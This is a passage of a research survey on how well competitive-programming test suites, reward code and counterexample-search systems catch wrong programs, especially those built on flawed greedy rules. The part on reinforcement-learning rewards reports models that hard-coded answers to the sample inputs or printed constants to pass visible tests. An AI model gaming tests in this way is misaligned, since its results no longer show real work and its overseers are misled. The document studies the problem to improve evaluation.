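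*AetherCode*, from August 2025, reports true positive and true negative rates of 100% for its 456 problems. Its team collected over 30,000 human programs, including at least 20 incorrect ones for each problem. A model built the first tests, and 67 experienced contest programmers then wrote more to catch the incorrect programs that still passed.

The 100% therefore describes how the team built the tests and doesn't predict how well the tests would do on new programs. If 3% of the wrong programs for a problem use a particular greedy rule, a random sample of 20 wrong programs has a 54% chance of including none that use it. The team recognized this weakness for problems with fewer than 50 incorrect programs, and had contest gold medalists with problem-setting experience review every suite.

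AutoCode (Zhou and colleagues, October 2025) compared five sets of tests on the same 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems. Half of the submissions were correct. The table converts the paper's error rates to true positive and true negative rates.

| Test suites | True positive rate | True negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% |
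| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% |

The original CodeContests tests rejected slightly more incorrect programs than the CodeContests+ tests, but they also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. Rebuilding the tests helped mainly by letting more correct programs pass. AutoCode's tests rejected the highest share of incorrect programs and the lowest share of correct ones, though that was still about one correct program in seven.

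On a second set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode had a true positive rate of 98.8% and a true negative rate of 98.7%. The programs tested in this set came from language models, and a newer model wrote the tests, so the improvement can't be attributed to the method alone. For the same reason, the rates from *AetherCode*'s and HardTests' own evaluations can't be ranked against AutoCode's. Only the rates in the table come from a shared pool of programs, and they count wrong greedy rules together with every other kind of error.

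### Weak tests as a training reward

Test suites also help to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for the same problem, and each program that passes the tests earns a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that earned more than the group's average. A common method, which Wang and colleagues used, computes for each program

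advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs, of which two are correct, four use the same wrong greedy rule, and two crash. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Programs | Advantage if the tests miss the greedy error | Advantage if one test exposes it |
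| --- | --- | --- |
| Two correct | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Four with the wrong greedy rule | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Two that crash | −1.73 | −0.58 |

With the weak tests, training reinforces the wrong rule as strongly as the correct method, and in twice as many programs. A single counterexample makes those programs fail, so training discourages the wrong rule instead. If an illegal test makes all eight programs fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

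Some training gives partial credit, as the informatics olympiads do. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to the fraction of tests passed. The greedy program "largest coin first" would receive about 0.61 on random amounts from 1 to 1000. A correct program would receive more, but if none of the model's attempts was correct, the greedy program could have the highest reward in its group.

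He and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B twice on the same roughly 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, HardTests. They tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. The model solved 38.5% of them on a single attempt before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests, and 39.4% after training with HardTests. With ten attempts, it solved 59, 60 and 68 problems respectively. HardTests clearly helped with ten attempts, but the single-attempt gain over the untrained model was only about one problem.

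Wang and colleagues found small gains too. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with *CodeContests+* tests solved 81.2% of medium LiveCodeBench problems, up from 78.6% with the original tests, and 34.0% of hard ones, up from 32.9%.

Adding tests can also cause correct programs to fail. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added 430,215 correctness tests to CodeContests problems. They note that a new failure can mean an illegal test, a mislabelled program or an unsuitable problem, so they dropped tests, programs and whole problems that looked unreliable. This left 2,723 of the 12,275 problems.

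Training with the extra correctness tests raised all three models' single-attempt scores on the paper's own test problems, for example from 43.5% to 46.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. But on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems from another source, all three scored between one and two points lower than when trained with the original tests.

The code that turns test results into a reward can also be too lenient. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) measured this with 100 incorrect programs. The first version of the reward code, which gave credit for printed output, accepted 55 of them. Requiring the right return value reduced the number accepted to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

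Hidden tests matter because a model can learn to pass the visible ones without solving the problem. Wu and colleagues inspected 700 programs written by one of their trained models and found 56 that contained stored answers to the sample inputs. Four more printed a constant or a similar guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test.

### Outputs decided by majority vote

Language models wrote the problems used to train X-Coder's models, so no contest judge had ever accepted a solution to them. To get the expected output for each test input, Wu and colleagues ran several model-written programs and took the most common output. They checked this method on 500 existing problems with known outputs. With eight programs written by the reasoning model R1, the most common output was wrong on 5.27% of the tests.

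Increasing the number of voting programs from four to sixteen reduced the error only from 5.61% to 4.87%. If each program had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least half were wrong would fall from 18% to 0.7%. The much smaller actual improvement suggests that the programs often failed on the same tests.

Mixing models gave a larger gain. In a separate comparison, four programs by R1 produced the right output on 89.91% of tests, while a mix of two by R1 and two by another model, Qwen3-235B, produced it on 92.55%. Programs by different models seem less likely to share a mistake, though they still can.

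A wrong greedy rule can win such a vote if enough programs share it, just as it could produce a large group among AlphaCode's programs. Suppose five of eight programs pay an amount with "largest coin first" and three use dynamic programming. With coins of 1, 10 and 25, all eight output two coins for 20. For 30, five programs output six coins and three output three, so six becomes the expected answer. The resulting test accepts the greedy programs and rejects the correct ones, and training on it would reinforce the error.

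The overall error rate can understate this problem. If a greedy rule fails on 5% of a problem's tests and wins every vote, 95% of the expected outputs are right, but the 5% with wrong outputs are the only tests that could have distinguished the rule from a correct method.

For each problem, Wu and colleagues next chose the program whose answers best matched half of the voted outputs, then confirmed the choice on the other half. The second check can't detect a shared greedy error, because both halves come from the same vote. In the coin example, a greedy program would score perfectly on both halves.

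The researchers also had people examine 150 of the generated problems, and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs. About 94% of these came from a single formatting fault that left the expected output empty, and the researchers then filtered those cases out. They acknowledge that mistakes shared by the models can survive the vote.

A slow, brute-force program that tries every possibility is a safer source of answers because it doesn't rely on a greedy rule. For problems that AutoCode invents, the model writes both a fast solution and a brute-force one, and the system discards the problem if their answers differ. This check raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. For problems without a human solution, He and colleagues propose a similar approach, with ten small inputs to test correctness and one very large input to test speed.

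The eleven intervals that defeat "fewest conflicts first" have only 2,048 subsets, so brute force can solve them. Finding such intervals is harder, and newer systems such as CodeHacker do it by searching for inputs that break a particular program.

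## Models searching for counterexamples, 2025 to 2026

Test writers have to guess which wrong programs people and models will write, but someone attacking a single program can read it first, as hackers on Codeforces do, and design an input to break the rule it uses.

### How to break one program

To attack a greedy program, an attacker finds the greedy rule in the code, works out what must be true for the rule to be correct, builds a valid input where that condition fails, and compares the program's answer with a reference answer.

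A lecture-hall program might repeatedly grant the request with the fewest conflicts. This rule can fail because the harm an interval does depends on how many members of the best set it blocks, and an interval with only two conflicts can block two of them. To exploit this, the attacker starts with the intended answer, four intervals in a row, and adds a fifth that overlaps the second and third. The attacker then adds conflicts to the two end intervals until the fifth has the fewest. The result is the eleven-interval input from earlier, on which the program grants three requests and a reference solution grants four.

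A failed proof often suggests an input that will mislead the algorithm. An exchange argument for this rule fails when the chosen interval overlaps two members of the optimal set, so the attack constructs an input where this happens. For the heaviest-first rule, the proof of the Rado–Edmonds theorem gives weights for a counterexample.

The reference answer doesn't have to be optimal. If the program grants three requests and someone finds four that don't overlap, the program is wrong, whether or not five were possible. A program that reports an impossibly good score is harder to prove wrong, because someone has to show that no legal answer reaches that score.

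### Stress testing

An attacker who can't guess the assumption can search for a failure blindly. A stress test does this in a loop:

1. A generator makes a small random input that obeys the problem's limits.
2. The program under test and a slow brute-force solver, which tries every possibility, both run on it.
3. If their answers agree, the loop starts again with a new input.
4. If the answers differ, the test shrinks the input. It removes or reduces one part at a time and keeps each change that leaves the answers different, until no single change does.

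Suppose the coins are 1, 10 and 25, and the generator draws amounts from 1 to 1000. The brute-force solver tries every possible number of 25s and 10s and makes up the rest with 1s. The greedy program, which takes the largest coin first, fails on 39% of these amounts, so finding the first failure takes between two and three draws on average. Suppose the first draw is 412 and the second is 634. Both programs use 19 coins for 412. For 634, the greedy program uses 34 coins, twenty-five 25s and nine 1s. The solver checks 845 payments and finds one with 31 coins: twenty-four 25s, three 10s and four 1s.

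The test can shrink 634 by subtracting the value of one coin at a time, keeping each result only if the rule still fails on it. Subtracting 25s leads to 34. The rule is right on 9 and 24, so the test can't subtract another 25 or a 10, but it can subtract 1s until it reaches 30. It stops there because the rule is right on 29, 20 and 5. These three kinds of step lead to 30 from every failing amount. At 30, the rule uses six coins instead of three 10s, which is much easier to understand than using 34 coins instead of 31 at 634.

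Shrinking is also greedy and can get stuck. If the test could only subtract 1, it would stop at 630, because the rule gives the correct answer for 629. 630 would still be a valid counterexample, but a less readable one.

The main weakness of stress testing is that brute force works only on small inputs. Thirty lecture-hall requests have over a billion subsets. A rule that fails only on long inputs, or on small ones with a rare structure, can pass many hours of testing. Even so, an agent guide reproduced in *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) prescribes a brute-force solver, a random generator and a comparison of outputs as standard contest practice.

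### REFUTE

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) pointed out that most benchmarks test whether language models can produce solutions, and few test whether they can find what is wrong with one. Their benchmark, REFUTE, released in February 2025, contains 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces. For each program, the model must produce a valid input that makes it fail. The researchers removed programs that random search could break, so a model can't score well just by trying many inputs.

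The best models found counterexamples for at most about 9% of the programs (about 29), whether they answered a prompt directly or worked as agents that could run code. Judging by their contest ratings, the same models should have been able to solve up to 48% of the problems.

Some of the programs had passed all the setters' tests and failed only when another contestant hacked them. The success rate on these was about 4%. These programs are the closest match in any of these benchmarks to an accepted greedy program with a hidden error.

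Sinha and colleagues also tried a guided random search, in which the model writes its own code to run a stress test. A stress test can show that two programs disagree, but not which one is wrong. In 35% of samples, the search ended in a false counterexample, mostly because the model's brute-force solver was wrong.

For optimization problems, a partial remedy is to have both programs print their solutions as well as their scores. Suppose a bug makes the brute-force coin solver consider only payments that include a 10. For an amount of 25, it reports seven coins, while the greedy program reports one. The greedy payment is legal and uses fewer coins, so the solver must be wrong. If the solver instead allowed a coin worth 5 because of a misreading of the problem, it would report fewer coins than the greedy program for many amounts, but its printed payments would include a coin that doesn't exist.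 This check fails only if the person or program doing the checking relies on the same misreading. *Learning to Disprove*, a 2026 paper on counterexamples in mathematics, goes further by having one model propose a counterexample and another write a formal proof that it works.

### Whether refuting is harder than solving

The gap between 9% and 48% suggests that refuting a program can be harder than solving the problem, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the 48% is estimated from ratings rather than measured on these problems. The researchers also chose programs that were hard to break, but did not select the problems for difficulty.

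In principle, either solving a problem or refuting an incorrect program for it can be the harder task. If a program fails on a large share of inputs, anyone with a correct solution can refute it by comparing the two on a few random inputs. REFUTE's filter removed the programs for which this works, so knowing the solution helps much less there. Forišek's altered program is wrong only on inputs that satisfy a logical formula, so refuting it means solving the formula, even if the original problem is trivial.

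The "fewest conflicts first" rule falls somewhere between. A sort and one pass through the list solve the lecture-hall problem, but a counterexample to the rule needs at least nine intervals, most of which only add conflicts to the good choices.

### TestCase-Eval

Unlike REFUTE, TestCase-Eval has a human score for comparison. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, using 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 and 200 incorrect human-written programs for each. They left out problems with multiple correct answers, and kept a problem only if ten correct programs agreed on its outputs.

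The benchmark has two tasks. For fault coverage, the model sees only the problem statement and writes N test inputs. If F(tᵢ) is the set of wrong programs that test tᵢ exposes, and F is the set of all of them, the score is

Cov@N = |F(t₁) ∪ … ∪ F(t_N)| / |F|.

In the fault exposure task, the model sees the problem statement and one wrong program, and can write only one test input to make the program fail. The score is the share of programs it breaks.

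| | Coverage, 1 test | Coverage, 20 tests | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% |

Reading the program raised the experts' success with a single test from 56% to 93%, though their scores come from only 20 problems. Sixteen of the 19 models did worse when they could read the program than when they wrote one test without seeing it. The two tasks use different samples of wrong programs, so this doesn't show that reading the code hurt the models. It suggests that they gained little from it and mostly wrote generally difficult inputs in both tasks.

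Those inputs are good at exposing common mistakes, which explains the high coverage with 20 tests. But an input that is merely large or extreme won't break a greedy rule that fails only on a particular arrangement of intervals. The models exposed wrong answers more easily than slowness. Qwen3-32B broke 52.2% of the programs that had failed with a wrong answer and 21.2% of those that had run out of time.

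### CodeHacker

In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system for attacking programs. It starts by calibrating the validator and the checker, the two tools that decide whether an attack counts. To test the validator, a model writes an illegal input that the validator might accept and a legal but unusual one that it might reject. If the validator misjudges either input, the model repairs it and tries again. The model tests and repairs the checker in a similar way, using a wrong output that looks right and a right output that looks odd. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems.

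Calibration found some validators that were too strict and others that were too loose. In one problem, memory blocks have sizes 2ᵇ, with b from 0 to 29, but the CodeContests+ validator required b to be at least 1. No test could include a block of size 1, so the tests could not catch a program that mishandled such blocks. In another problem, the statement allowed 100,000 friendships among up to 2,000 people, but the validator allowed nearly two million, enough to make a correct program exceed the time limit.

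Next, a "code analyst" looks for weaknesses in the target program. It can run the program on small probe inputs to test a suspicion, and it can do calculations, for example to see whether some intermediate value would overflow. Its plan then guides the generators, of which there are three:

- The first produces random, very large or specially structured inputs.
- The second has the model write inputs aimed at the suspected flaw. This is the one suited to a wrong greedy rule.
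- The third attacks programs that compare strings by a numerical fingerprint, by constructing different strings with the same fingerprint.

An attack succeeds if the validator accepts the input, the standard solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. The model has up to five rounds to revise an input. The model never writes the expected output, a step that caused most of the false counterexamples in REFUTE. Expert programmers inspected 600 of the resulting inputs and found them all valid.

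Shi and colleagues found about 6,000 wrong programs that the CodeContests+ tests accepted and the official tests rejected, and used them as targets. DeepSeek V3.2 found counterexamples for 64.83% of its targets, GPT-5-Mini for 51.40% and Gemini 3.0 Flash for 35.65%. With its reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V3.2 found counterexamples for 23.76% of the same targets. This is the best evidence that finding counterexamples depends on working through the program, since only the reasoning changed.

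The parts of the system mattered less than the model. Shi and colleagues removed them one at a time with GPT-5-Mini as the attacker:

| Version | Targets broken |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 51.40% |
| Without the fingerprint attack | 51.00% |
| Without the stress generator | 50.12% |
| Without the code analyst | 49.86% |
| Without repeated revision | 46.60% |

The fingerprint attack broke every program it applied to, but only about 0.4% of the programs used fingerprints. Removing the code analyst lowered performance by only 1.5 points. GPT-5-Mini could presumably still read the program when it wrote the inputs, so the drop doesn't measure how much reading the code helps.

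Adding the successful inputs to CodeContests+ raised its true negative rate from about 85% to 96%, which means the new tests caught roughly three quarters of the wrong programs that the old ones had missed. But the targets came from the same dataset that Shi and colleagues used to measure the improvement, so, as with *AetherCode*, the suite may perform worse on new programs.

The strengthened tests also worked better as a training reward. Shi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B once with the original CodeContests+ tests and once with the strengthened ones, then tested it on 287 problems from AtCoder, a contest site that supplied none of the training problems. Based on its percentages at each difficulty level, the model solved 122 problems on a single attempt before training, 126 after training with the original tests and 134 after training with the strengthened ones.

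### Why 9% and 65% are not a trend

Models scored 9% on REFUTE in February 2025 and 65% on CodeHacker a year later, but the benchmarks differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

| | REFUTE | TestCase-Eval, exposure | CodeHacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong programs | 324 that blind random search doesn't break | A sample of rejected human programs | Programs that CodeContests+ accepts and the official tests reject |
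| Failures that count | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs, crashes, excess time or memory | Wrong outputs, crashes, excess time or memory |
| Help for the model | None, or an agent that runs code | None | Code execution, three generators, up to five rounds |
| Best model | About 9% | 43.8% | 64.83% |

The choice of targets probably matters most. Every CodeHacker target fails some official test, so a contest setter had already found an input that breaks it, by design or at random. REFUTE includes programs that passed the setters' tests, and models did worst on those. CodeHacker also didn't exclude programs that random search can break, and one of its generators is a random search. Finally, it counts a large input that makes a slow program time out as a success, although a timeout doesn't show whether a greedy rule is correct.

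Models have improved a lot since early 2025, and a current one would probably break far more than 9% of REFUTE's programs, but no current model seems to have a published score. None of the three studies reports results for greedy problems separately, so nobody has measured whether wrong greedy rules are easier or harder for models to break than other errors.

### How common hidden errors are

Shi and colleagues used their counterexamples to re-grade programs that models had written. They call the resulting benchmark CodeHackerBench. Scores fell slightly for all the models. The last column below, calculated from the paper's scores, gives the share of previously accepted programs that turned out to be wrong.

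| Model | Solved, old tests | Solved, harder tests | Accepted programs found wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% |

Gemini led GPT-5-Mini by 0.2 points before and trailed it by 0.2 points afterwards. This change is too small to support Shi and colleagues' interpretation that GPT-5-Mini is more robust, because even with 2,000 problems, each score would have a standard error of about 0.9 points.

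The corrections are small, which is good news for benchmarks. About 2% of the programs that a rebuilt suite accepted from a strong model were wrong, compared with 30% to 62% under the older suites that AlphaCode's developers checked. The weakest model had the largest share of wrong programs among those that passed, as in the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues.

These percentages are lower bounds. If the harder tests catch three quarters of the hidden errors in models' programs, as they did in programs written by people, the true shares would be closer to 3% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 9% for Qwen3-32B. They could be even higher if models make mistakes that people don't, because the attacks targeted people's programs.

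Another major reason the figures are low is that few programs were wrong to begin with. DeepSeek V3.2 got 18.4% of the problems wrong under the harder tests, and the old tests had missed 1.7 percentage points of that, or about one wrong program in eleven.

All these figures assume a suite with dozens of carefully built tests, not the few samples in a problem statement.

### Models that attack their own programs

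Some models use the same methods, unprompted, to check their own work before submitting it. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GLM model spent 11 turns checking mathematical properties against a brute-force program in Python, then wrote a Rust solution that worked immediately. Gemma and Qwen models in the same experiment often rewrote their solutions without even running the tests they had.

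Looking for failures seems to help more generally. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had 12 models try to discover a hidden rule about words by proposing examples. Models that tried to disprove their own hypotheses did consistently better than those that tried to confirm them. This is a correlation between models, and better models may simply be more likely both to succeed at the game and to try to disprove their hypotheses. In *RefineRL* (2026), when a program passes its local tests, a "Skeptical-Agent" makes the model review it again for edge cases, hard-coded answers and slowness.

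*CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured what self-testing adds. Its agent can run short C++ snippets while planning, for example to check whether a greedy rule fails on a constructed counterexample. Once a program passes the public tests, the agent generates up to 32 more inputs. It gets the expected outputs from 16 brute-force programs that it writes independently, and keeps an output only if at least nine programs agree on it.

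The researchers tried these tests on 117 programs that had passed the public tests, 51 of which were wrong. The tests flagged 40 of the 51. They also flagged 19 of the 66 correct programs, more than a quarter, presumably because the vote had produced a wrong output or the input was illegal. Even brute-force programs can share a misreading of the problem. Removing the flagged programs reduced the share of wrong ones from 44% to 19%.

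The effect on the final score was modest. Wang and colleagues added the agent's parts one at a time, running it on DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode. The table shows how many of 167 recent *LiveCodeBench Pro* problems the agent solved at each step.

| Version | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone | 25.8% |
| With public tests | 43.7% |
| With snippets for checking ideas | 44.3% |
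| With generated tests | 46.1% |
| With notes from earlier problems | 48.5% |

Most of the improvement came from running the public tests, which fits the earlier conjecture that o3-mini failed so many samples because it couldn't run code. The snippets helped solve one more problem, and the generated tests three more. The agent could produce usable tests for only about 70% of the problems. A flagged program also still has to be repaired, which requires a different algorithm if the greedy rule itself is wrong. The reasoning version of the same model solved 58.1% of the problems with none of these tools.

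*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a dedicated attacker. One agent, the Oracle, builds a test suite for the problem, and another, the Hacker, reads the finished program, runs it, and looks for an input that breaks it. On a set of programs with known verdicts, using GPT-5.4, the Oracle alone detected 79.8% of the wrong programs and the Hacker alone 85.2%. Together they detected 90.6% and accepted 95.4% of the correct programs. These rates are higher than CodeHacker's, but CodeHacker's targets had already passed one strong test suite.

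With GPT-5.4, the whole system solved 82.4% of the problems from CodeContests, compared with 40.0% for a single attempt by the model. It is hard to say how much of this gain is due to the attacks, because the system also plans, repairs its programs and learns from thousands of earlier problems. When Li and colleagues gave the Hacker's accumulated experience to a version of the system in which no agent had any, the score rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. They report that the Hacker still covers some kinds of failure poorly, especially those that depend on number theory or small errors in geometric calculations.

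## Asking the model to write a proof first, 2026

A valid proof shows that a program is correct, while a failed search for counterexamples does not. Asking a model for a proof takes one sentence in the prompt. However, a model can write an invalid proof as fluently as a valid one, and the only flaw may be a single condition it didn't check.

### A false proof that reads well

Suppose a thief's knapsack holds 10 pounds and he must take each item whole or leave it. Item A weighs 6 pounds and is worth $12, while items B and C each weigh 5 pounds and are worth $9. A is worth $2 per pound and the others $1.80. If he follows the rule "most valuable per pound first", he takes A, has no room for B or C, and ends with $12. B and C together weigh exactly 10 pounds and are worth $18.

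A model could still defend the rule like this:

> Let g be the item with the highest value per pound, and let O be an optimal load. If O contains g, the first choice is safe. Otherwise, replace any item k in O with g. Since g is worth at least as much per pound as k, the load loses no value. The new load is therefore optimal, and it contains g. The remaining items form a smaller knapsack problem, and the same argument applies to it.

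This closely follows the valid proof for "earliest finish first", but it fails at the swap. If O contains B and C, replacing B with A changes the weight from 10 pounds to 10 − 5 + 6 = 11, which is over the limit. The new load would also be worth $21, more than the supposed optimum, which alone should have been a warning. To get back under the limit, the thief must also remove C, leaving only A, worth $12.

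*From Dynamic Programs to Greedy Algorithms* (2025) explains that every change in an exchange argument must keep the solution valid and optimal. The lecture-hall proof checks that the swap creates no overlaps, but the false proof never checks that the swap stays within the weight limit. The false proof's claim about value is also wrong in general. A one-pound item worth $3 is worth more per pound than a ten-pound item worth $20, but swapping the heavy item for the light one loses $17. For a swap to be safe, g must weigh no more than k and be worth at least as much, and a higher value per pound guarantees neither condition.

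The argument works if the thief can take fractions of items. Exchanging one pound of B for one pound of A leaves the weight unchanged and adds 20 cents. The false proof differs mainly by swapping whole items instead of equal weights.

A sample test might not expose the error either. If the knapsack held 11 pounds, the greedy rule would take A and B for $21, which is optimal.

### GPT-4o and Claude with and without proofs

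Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, tested whether asking for a proof leads to better programs. They took 315 Codeforces problems from CodeContests, 15 for each combination of seven problem types and three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each attempted every problem once with each of two prompts. One prompt asked for Python code with no explanation, and the other asked for "a detailed algorithmic plan and mathematical proof of your approach" before the code.

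| Problems accepted | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 315, code only | 145 (46.0%) | 196 (62.2%) |
| All 315, proof first | 116 (36.8%) | 200 (63.5%) |
| The 45 greedy problems, proof first | 13 (28.9%) | 29 (64.4%) |

GPT-4o solved 29 fewer problems when it had to write a proof first, while Claude solved four more. Under the proof-first prompt, GPT-4o did worst on greedy problems, and Jha and Jha say that its losses were also greatest there. But they don't give either model's greedy score for the code-only prompt, so the size of the drop is unknown. If GPT-4o's losses had been spread evenly across problem types, it would have lost about four greedy problems, and its code-only score on them would have been 17 of 45, or 38%.

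There were only 45 greedy problems, so GPT-4o's true rate on this type could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43%. That range includes its scores on all six other types. Each problem went to the first matching type on the list, so the greedy group excludes any problem that Codeforces users had also tagged as dynamic programming or graphs. The group may therefore be missing some of the problems where it is hardest to choose between a greedy rule and dynamic programming.

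Jha and Jha call their explanation "context poisoning". When the prompt demands a proof, GPT-4o often invents a wrong rule and a false justification for it, then writes a program that follows the rule. This fits the remark in *LiveCodeBench Pro* that models often gave confident but incorrect arguments for their solutions. Jha and Jha base their explanation on reading GPT-4o's output, but they don't count how many proofs were false or how many programs followed a false one.

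### Other possible reasons for the drop

Each program ran on at most three public tests, so "accepted" means little more than passing the samples. A program with a plausible but wrong greedy rule could pass, and if writing a proof had then led GPT-4o to correct the rule, its score would not have changed. The study therefore can't show whether proofs help with errors that the samples miss, only that GPT-4o failed more of the samples after writing a proof.

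Light testing may also have favoured the code-only prompt by passing some brute-force programs that a full test suite would have rejected as too slow. On the 15 hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved four with code alone and two with proofs. Jha and Jha attribute its code-only successes to brute-force calculation, which it stopped using when the prompt called for a derivation.

The judge also required the exact expected output, so on problems with several right answers it could reject a correct program.

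The proof-first prompt asked for both a plan and a proof, and no third prompt asked for a plan alone, so either could have caused the drop. Memorization could also have contributed, because the problems predate both models' training cutoffs. A model that has seen an accepted program may reproduce it more easily when asked only for code than when asked to write a proof first.

The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer affected Claude more than GPT-4o. Claude often wrote over 1,000 tokens before starting its program, and some answers reached the limit before the program was complete. Its compile errors rose from 9 to 31. Among its programs that did compile, the share accepted rose from 196 of 306 (64%) to 200 of 284 (70%). Proofs may have helped Claude more than the rise from 196 to 200 accepted programs suggests, although this comparison is too favourable if the programs that failed to compile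 were mostly for hard problems. GPT-4o had only six compile errors with proofs, so cut-off programs explain little of its drop.

GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and has no built-in reasoning stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, did not show the same drop, so the harm isn't a general effect of asking for a proof.

### Separating the idea from the code

A better test of whether a bad plan leads to a bad program is to change the plan and keep the same coding model. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) did this with editorials, the solution explanations that organizers publish after a contest. An editorial describes the algorithm and explains why it works, usually in less detail than a full proof.

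The researchers tested 19 models on 83 problems from seven contests. Each model wrote a program from the problem statement alone, then from the statement and an editorial it had written, and then from the statement and the official editorial. The researchers ran every program on the contest's full test suite. The problems did not come from the large contest sites, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

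| Model | Code only | Own editorial first | Official editorial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 21.7% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.2% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Average of all 19 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

The official editorials helped every model. Writing their own editorials helped eight models, hurt ten and left one unchanged, so the average barely moved. GPT-4o again did worse after explaining its approach, but the drop was only from six solved problems to three. R1 gained the most and did slightly better with its own editorials than with the official ones.

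Models often failed even when they had a correct idea. On the hardest third of the problems, giving them the official editorials raised the average score only from 8.0% to 16.5%. In many of the remaining failures, they didn't turn the idea into a correct and fast program.

To find out how often the idea itself was wrong, an experienced competitor with an informatics olympiad medal graded 22 editorials, one each by GPT-5 and R1 for 11 problems from the same exam, without knowing which model had written them. Fifteen described a correct algorithm, and 12 of these led to accepted programs. Of the other three programs, two were too slow and one crashed. Of the seven incorrect editorials, five described a wrong algorithm and two had the right idea in a form too slow for the limits. None of the seven led to an accepted program. So five of the ten rejected programs came from a wrong algorithm, but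 the sample is small and comes from one exam and a single grader.

Most of the wrong editorials described the task accurately. For a problem called *Dependency Flood*, GPT-5 passed values forward through a network but left out the backward pass the solution also needed. For another problem, R1 treated a restricted shift as free movement, so its construction wasn't always legal. Similarly, the knapsack swap fails because it allows a move that the constraints forbid.

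A mismatch between the model's method and the official one was only a weak sign of error. On one problem, the official solution used binary search and a segment tree, while a model's editorial used simulation or a greedy approach. But the grader also found correct editorials whose methods differed from the official ones, and an incorrect editorial whose method had the same label as the official one.

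When a model writes an incorrect editorial and then fails, the editorial may not be the cause, since the problem may have been too hard for the model either way. In a further experiment, Hadhoud and colleagues gave three models editorials written by other, mostly stronger models. All three did at least as well with these as with their own, and often much better. This is stronger evidence, because it shows that the plan clearly affects the program, which makes it plausible that a false plan can commit a model to a wrong rule. Hadhoud and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the models that did worse with their own editorials. They don't report scores by type of problem, so their results don't show that greedy problems are especially vulnerable.

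### How well models prove algorithms correct

The editorial grader judged whether the algorithm was correct and did not check whether the argument for it was complete, so a correct greedy rule with a flawed proof could still pass.

For *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), Ding, Soldà and colleagues mixed model-written answers with students' answers to two take-home algorithms exams at ETH Zurich. The graders did not know that any answers came from a model. GPT-4o narrowly failed both exams, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, passed them with 62% and 92%. Graders found unjustified claims in GPT-4o's answers to seven of the eight exercises and in o1-preview's answers to three.

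Several graders said that misleading claims took much more work to assess than correct solutions, because they had to disprove arguments that looked sound. Similarly, to reject the false knapsack proof with confidence, a reader has to find a load for which the swap is illegal.

Proofs often fail at the step that applies a familiar fact to new constraints. Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, asked models for 34 proofs about algorithms that plan routes for robots. Each proof had to bound how much worse the algorithm's route could be than the best one, much like the proof that "shortest first" always finds at least half the optimal number of intervals. Given only the problem and the algorithm, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on nine of the 34. The most common error across all the models was a conclusion that did not follow from the previous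 step.

A general template for reasoning step by step made little difference. Supplying lemmas (intermediate results) from the original papers helped more, raising the open model Qwen3.5 from 3 successes to 15. But models often applied a lemma without checking that its conditions held. The false knapsack proof has the same flaw, because swapping items by value per pound is safe only when their weights are equal.

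Yang and colleagues also removed the names of known algorithms and problems, because a name could prompt a model to recite a proof from its training data. A model that correctly proves the greedy rule "earliest finish first" may likewise be repeating a textbook proof, so its success is weak evidence that it can prove a new rule.

### Proofs of false statements

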